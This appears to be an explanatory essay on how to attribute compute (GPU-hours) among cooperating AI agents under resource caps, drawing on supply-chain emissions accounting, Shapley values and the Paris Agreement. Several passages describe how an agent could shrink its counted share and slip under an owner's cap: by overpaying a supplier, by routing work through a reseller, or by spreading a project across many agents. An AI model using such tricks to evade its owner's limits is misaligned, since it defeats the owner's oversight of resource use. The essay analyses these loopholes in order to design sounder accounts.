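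NewClimate Institute's *Why Scope 3 emissions accounting matters* warns that ledgers could let companies shed responsibility for most of their emissions. Liabilities pass only from seller to buyer, so an oil company's ledger would include emissions from drilling and refining but not from the fuel its customers burn, which Scope 3 does include. The coalition says it wants to complement the existing system, though NewClimate Institute finds this hard to reconcile with some members' public positions.

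An agent's ledger would have the same gap. If 200 other archives adopt A's index program, the GPU-hours they use are recorded on their own ledgers, and none are attributed to A.

### Splitting each unit between supplier and customer

Lenzen, Murray and colleagues (2007), in *Shared producer and consumer responsibility*, look for a way to divide responsibility between producers and consumers rather than assign it all to one or the other. In their example, they measure the hectares of land needed at each stage of supplying food in a glass jar. Under the simplest version of their rule, each supplier keeps half of the responsibility that reaches it and passes the other half to its customer.

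The mine uses 8 hectares, keeps responsibility for 4 and passes responsibility for the other 4 to the glass maker. The glass maker adds 0.4 of its own, keeps half of the resulting 4.4, and so on. The shares add up to the real total of 8.8 hectares.

Now the food manufacturer starts selling through a reseller that uses no land and does nothing to the food. The reseller keeps half of what it receives, so the consumer's share falls by half, from 0.7 to 0.35 hectares.

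| Party | Land it uses | Half kept | Half kept, with a reseller | Share kept depends on value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sand mine | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Glass maker | 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Container maker | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| Food manufacturer | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.74 |
| Reseller | 0 | – | 0.35 | 0 |
| Consumer | 0 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Sum | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

The last column shows the solution Lenzen and colleagues propose. Each supplier keeps a share equal to its value added divided by its net output. Value added is what the supplier earns from sales minus what it pays other firms for supplies. The container maker adds $4.8 million of value to a product worth $8 million, so it keeps 60%. A reseller that adds no value keeps no share and doesn't change anyone else's. Lenzen and colleagues also see value added as a rough measure of control, since a firm that transforms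 a product usually adds more value than one that passes it on.

This solves the reseller problem for firms but is hard to apply to agents. A and B don't sell anything, so they have no value added. And a reseller that makes a profit adds value in the accounting sense, even if it does no useful work.

A's share would also depend on what C charges. At the prices used earlier, C buys $50 of processing from D and sells the index for $160. Its value added is $110, so it passes on 50/160, or about 31%, of the GPU-hours that reach it. If C doubled its price to $320 for the same index, it would pass on about 16%. Under a cap, A could therefore reduce the GPU-hours attributed to it by overpaying C.

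Gillenwater (2023), in *What is Greenhouse Gas Accounting?*, objects to using prices because they include things, like the value of a luxury brand, that have no connection with physical emissions.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value is a standard way in game theory to divide a joint cost. Applying it here requires a list of who is responsible for each piece of consumption. The parties are then added to the calculation one at a time, and each is assigned all the consumption it is responsible for that no earlier party has been assigned. A party's Shapley value is the average amount it is assigned over every possible order.

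There are 24 orders in which the four parties can join. If A joins first, its share is all 100 GPU-hours and the others' shares are zero. If the order is D, C, B, A, the shares are 20 for D, 40 for C, 30 for B and 10 for A. Each party's average share is easy to calculate because each piece of the total can be handled separately. For example, A, C and D are all responsible for D's 20 GPU-hours. Each of them joins before the other two in a third of the orders, so each has an average share of 6⅔ of those GPU-hours.

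| Consumption | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's 10 | 10 | | | |
| B's 30 | 15 | 15 | | |
| C's 40 | 20 | | 20 | |
| D's 20 | 6⅔ | | 6⅔ | 6⅔ |
| Total | 51⅔ | 15 | 26⅔ | 6⅔ |

The totals add up to 100. If D used 3 more GPU-hours, the shares of A, C and D would each rise by 1 and B's would stay the same. One property a fair rule should have, according to *A unified cooperative model for environmental costs in supply chains* by Ciardiello, Genovese and Simpson, is that a party's charge doesn't change because of a process it isn't responsible for.

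However, the formula doesn't determine who is responsible for what. The table uses what Ciardiello and colleagues call downstream responsibility, under which customers share responsibility for what their suppliers do. Under upstream responsibility, suppliers share responsibility for what their customers do, so B, C and D would share A's 10 GPU-hours with it, and A would not be responsible for any of the others' use. A's share would be 2.5 GPU-hours instead of 51⅔, and D's would be 42.5 instead of 6⅔.

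An intermediary is a problem here too. Suppose C buys D's processing through a reseller, R, which uses no computing. Four parties, including R, are now responsible for D's 20 GPU-hours, so each is assigned 5.

| | A | B | C | R | D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without R | 51⅔ | 15 | 26⅔ | – | 6⅔ | 100 |
| With R | 50 | 15 | 25 | 5 | 5 | 100 |

A was over its cap of 50 and is now exactly at it, although every machine did the same work as before. Adding more resellers between A and each of its helpers would lower A's share further, toward its direct use of 10. Leaving out parties that use nothing wouldn't help for long, since R could run one small program to qualify.

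Ciardiello and colleagues study what happens when a firm splits in two. Under the upstream version of the rule, the two halves together pay more than the original firm did, so a firm has no reason to split. In the archive job, C and R together are assigned 30 GPU-hours, compared with 26⅔ for C alone. But the other firms gain from the split, and Ciardiello and colleagues point out that they may collude to cause it. A could cause one by asking C to buy through a reseller. If C has no cap, it loses nothing by being assigned the extra 3⅓ GPU-hours.

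The next table compares A's share under each rule with what it would be if A did all the work itself.

| Rule | A's share of the original job | A's share if it does everything | Do the accounts add up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chain | 100 | 100 | no |
| Direct user | 10 | 100 | yes |
| E-liability, before A delivers | 100 | 100 | yes |
| Half kept, half passed on | 25 | 50 | yes |
| Shapley value, customers responsible | 51⅔ | 100 | yes |

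Only the whole-chain and E-liability accounts pass the outsourcing-neutrality test. Every rule that splits a unit among several parties gives A a smaller figure for delegated work, because it assigns some of the consumption to the helpers.

### When the best shares add up to more than 100%

*Double Counting in Supply Chain Carbon Footprinting* (Caro, Corbett and colleagues, 2013) shows that double counting can be the right policy. In its model, a supply chain's total emissions come from a set of processes, and any combination of firms can influence each process. A regulator assigns emissions to the firms and charges each firm in proportion to the emissions it is assigned. To get every firm to make the best possible effort, the regulator has to assign more than 100% of the total emissions, even if the charge per tonne equals the full harm a tonne does.

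A simplified example shows why. C and D can each reduce the 20 GPU-hours that D uses, C by sending cleaner data and D by improving its software. Each GPU-hour saved is worth $2 to society, and the regulator charges a firm $2 for each GPU-hour it assigns to that firm. Saving *e* GPU-hours costs either firm *e*²/4 dollars, so saving one more costs about *e*/2 dollars.

If each firm pays for half of D's use, saving a GPU-hour lowers the firm's bill by $1. The firm stops saving GPU-hours when the next one would cost more than $1 to save, which happens at *e* = 2. If each firm pays for all of D's use, it keeps saving until *e* = 4.

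| Share charged to each firm | Sum of shares | Saved by each | Total saved | Value of saving minus its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 2 | 4 | $6 |
| 100% | 200% | 4 | 8 | $8 |

The second row shows the best possible result. When two firms split the charge equally, each pays the whole cost of its effort but receives only half the benefit. If *t* is the charge per unit and *a*ᵢ is firm *i*'s share, the firm keeps saving until saving one more unit would cost *a*ᵢ*t*. The best result for society requires it to continue until that cost reaches *t*, so *a*ᵢ has to be 1 for every firm that can reduce the process's consumption. With *m* such firms, the shares add up to *m* × 100%.

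In *Carbon-Optimal and Carbon-Neutral Supply Chains* (2011), an earlier version of the paper, Caro, Corbett and colleagues call the usual focus on avoiding double counting "misguided" when the aim is to set incentives. They find the same result when a leading company volunteers to offset the whole supply chain's emissions and then recovers some of the cost through contracts with the other firms.

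The example assumes that C and D choose their efforts separately and that the regulator can't pay for those efforts directly. If the two firms merged, a single charge for 100% would be enough, because the merged firm would receive the whole benefit of both efforts. If only D could reduce its use, charging D alone would also be enough.

Together, the firms also pay far more than the value of the harm they do. After saving 8 GPU-hours, D uses 12, and each firm pays $24, so they pay $48 in total for $24 of harm. This might drive one of them out of business. The regulator could return $24, an amount fixed in advance, without weakening the incentive.

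*Incentives and Emission Responsibility Allocation in Supply Chains* (Gopalakrishnan et al., 2021) keeps the requirement that the shares add up to 100% and looks for the best rule that meets it. If firms know their own costs of cutting emissions but the regulator doesn't, dividing responsibility by the Shapley value minimises the largest possible gap between actual pollution and the best level.

Suppose that only one of C and D can save anything, and the regulator doesn't know which. If it charges D for everything and only C can save, the firms save nothing, although saving 4 GPU-hours would be best. An equal split limits the damage from guessing wrong, because the firms then save 2 GPU-hours whichever of them can save.

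The two results are compatible because Caro and colleagues describe what the best effort requires, while Gopalakrishnan and colleagues describe how close a regulator can come to it without charging for the same unit twice. Gillenwater's separation of inventories from compliance scores is also consistent with both. A regulator that wants to discourage a source strongly could score it at 2 tonnes for every tonne emitted, as long as nobody mistakes the score for a measurement.

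An agent close to its cap has a similar incentive, although neither result is about caps. Each GPU-hour that D saves gives A one more to use under a whole-chain account, but only a third of one under Shapley shares. To lower its Shapley share from 51⅔ to 50 GPU-hours, A would need D to save 5. Bringing in a reseller would also lower A's share to 50.

### Two claims on one reduction

Under the Paris Agreement, a country can pay for an emissions reduction in another country and count it towards its own climate target. The seller's measured emissions fall too, so governments have a strict rule to stop both countries from counting the same reduction.

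The agreement therefore requires a corresponding adjustment, in which the seller adds the reduction back to its emissions and the buyer subtracts it from its own. Suppose country X cuts its emissions from 110 to 100 million tonnes and sells the 10-million-tonne reduction to country Y, which emits 200 million tonnes.

| | X reports | Y reports | Sum | Real total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both count the reduction | 100 | 190 | 290 | 300 |
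| With a corresponding adjustment | 110 | 190 | 300 | 300 |

The adjustment also gives X a reason to be honest. If X sold 10 million tonnes of reductions but had cut nothing, it would have to report 120 million tonnes and find another 10 million tonnes of cuts to meet its target. This incentive works only if the target is demanding. If X's target is 150 million tonnes, it can sell reductions it never made and still meet the target.

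An owner can use the same double entry when agents trade unused budget. If A gives agent Z 10 GPU-hours of its cap, A's cap falls from 50 to 40 and Z's rises from 50 to 60. This is budget conservation between agents of equal rank. Double entry doesn't make netting any safer, because X's and Y's entries can be checked against national totals, but there is no such total for computing that A says it prevented.

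### What overlap does to a limit

Whether overlap is a problem depends on how the owner uses the accounts. If each party has a separate ceiling of 50 GPU-hours and counts its whole chain, A (100) and C (60) exceed the ceiling, while B and D stay within it. Counting D's 20 GPU-hours three times does no harm here because nobody adds the accounts together. It only makes the ceilings stricter than they would be with exclusive shares.

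A shared pool, by contrast, needs accounts that count each unit of resource use only once. Suppose the owner sets aside 100 GPU-hours for the whole job and subtracts each party's whole-chain report. The reports add up to 210, so the pool would seem empty before the work was finished. Raising the pool to 210 would let the original job finish, but it would also let A use 210 GPU-hours if it did everything itself.

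Exclusive shares have the opposite weakness, since all four parties in the archive job can be within a ceiling of 50 when each counts only its own use. If *n* parties each have a ceiling of *L*, a joint project can use up to *nL* without any party exceeding its ceiling. With a ceiling of 50, a project of a million GPU-hours needs 20,000 participants, which is conceivable if agents can start other agents. Budget conservation prevents this for subagents, but not for firms like C.

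Canada has considered limits of this kind for fossil-fuel projects. In 2016 the federal government pledged to consider upstream emissions when it assesses such projects, according to a second paper by Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, *Consistent Allocation of Emission Responsibility in Fossil Fuel Supply Chains*. The government could reject a project whose assigned emissions exceed a threshold, or make the firm offset them. The paper proposes dividing the emissions by the nucleolus, another rule from game theory, which minimizes the strongest complaint that any group of firms could have about its share. Gopalakrishnan says in *Essays on sustainable operations management* that this avoids the distortions of double counting.

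Rejection thresholds and offset requirements seem to need different accounts, though. Imagine a well, a pipeline and an export terminal that together emit 120 units, with a rejection threshold of 50. All three would pass if an exclusive rule assigned 40 units to each, but the terminal would fail if it had to count its whole chain. The exclusive rule works better for offsets, because whole-chain accounts would make the three firms pay to offset some of the same emissions two or three times.

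For agents, this means applying the cap to A's whole-chain figure of 100 and using exclusive shares to divide a bill or a pool. Even the whole-chain figure understates the resources used by some joint projects. Suppose A and Z each build half of a system in a shared code repository, using 50 GPU-hours apiece, and neither hires or instructs the other. Neither is part of the other's chain, so each reports 50 and stays within its cap.

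If one owner runs both agents, the owner can cap the project as a whole and record each GPU-hour once in the project's account, as a resource container does. The system's 100 GPU-hours would then exceed a project cap of 50. If the agents have different owners, someone has to persuade both to use one account and treat the two halves as one project.
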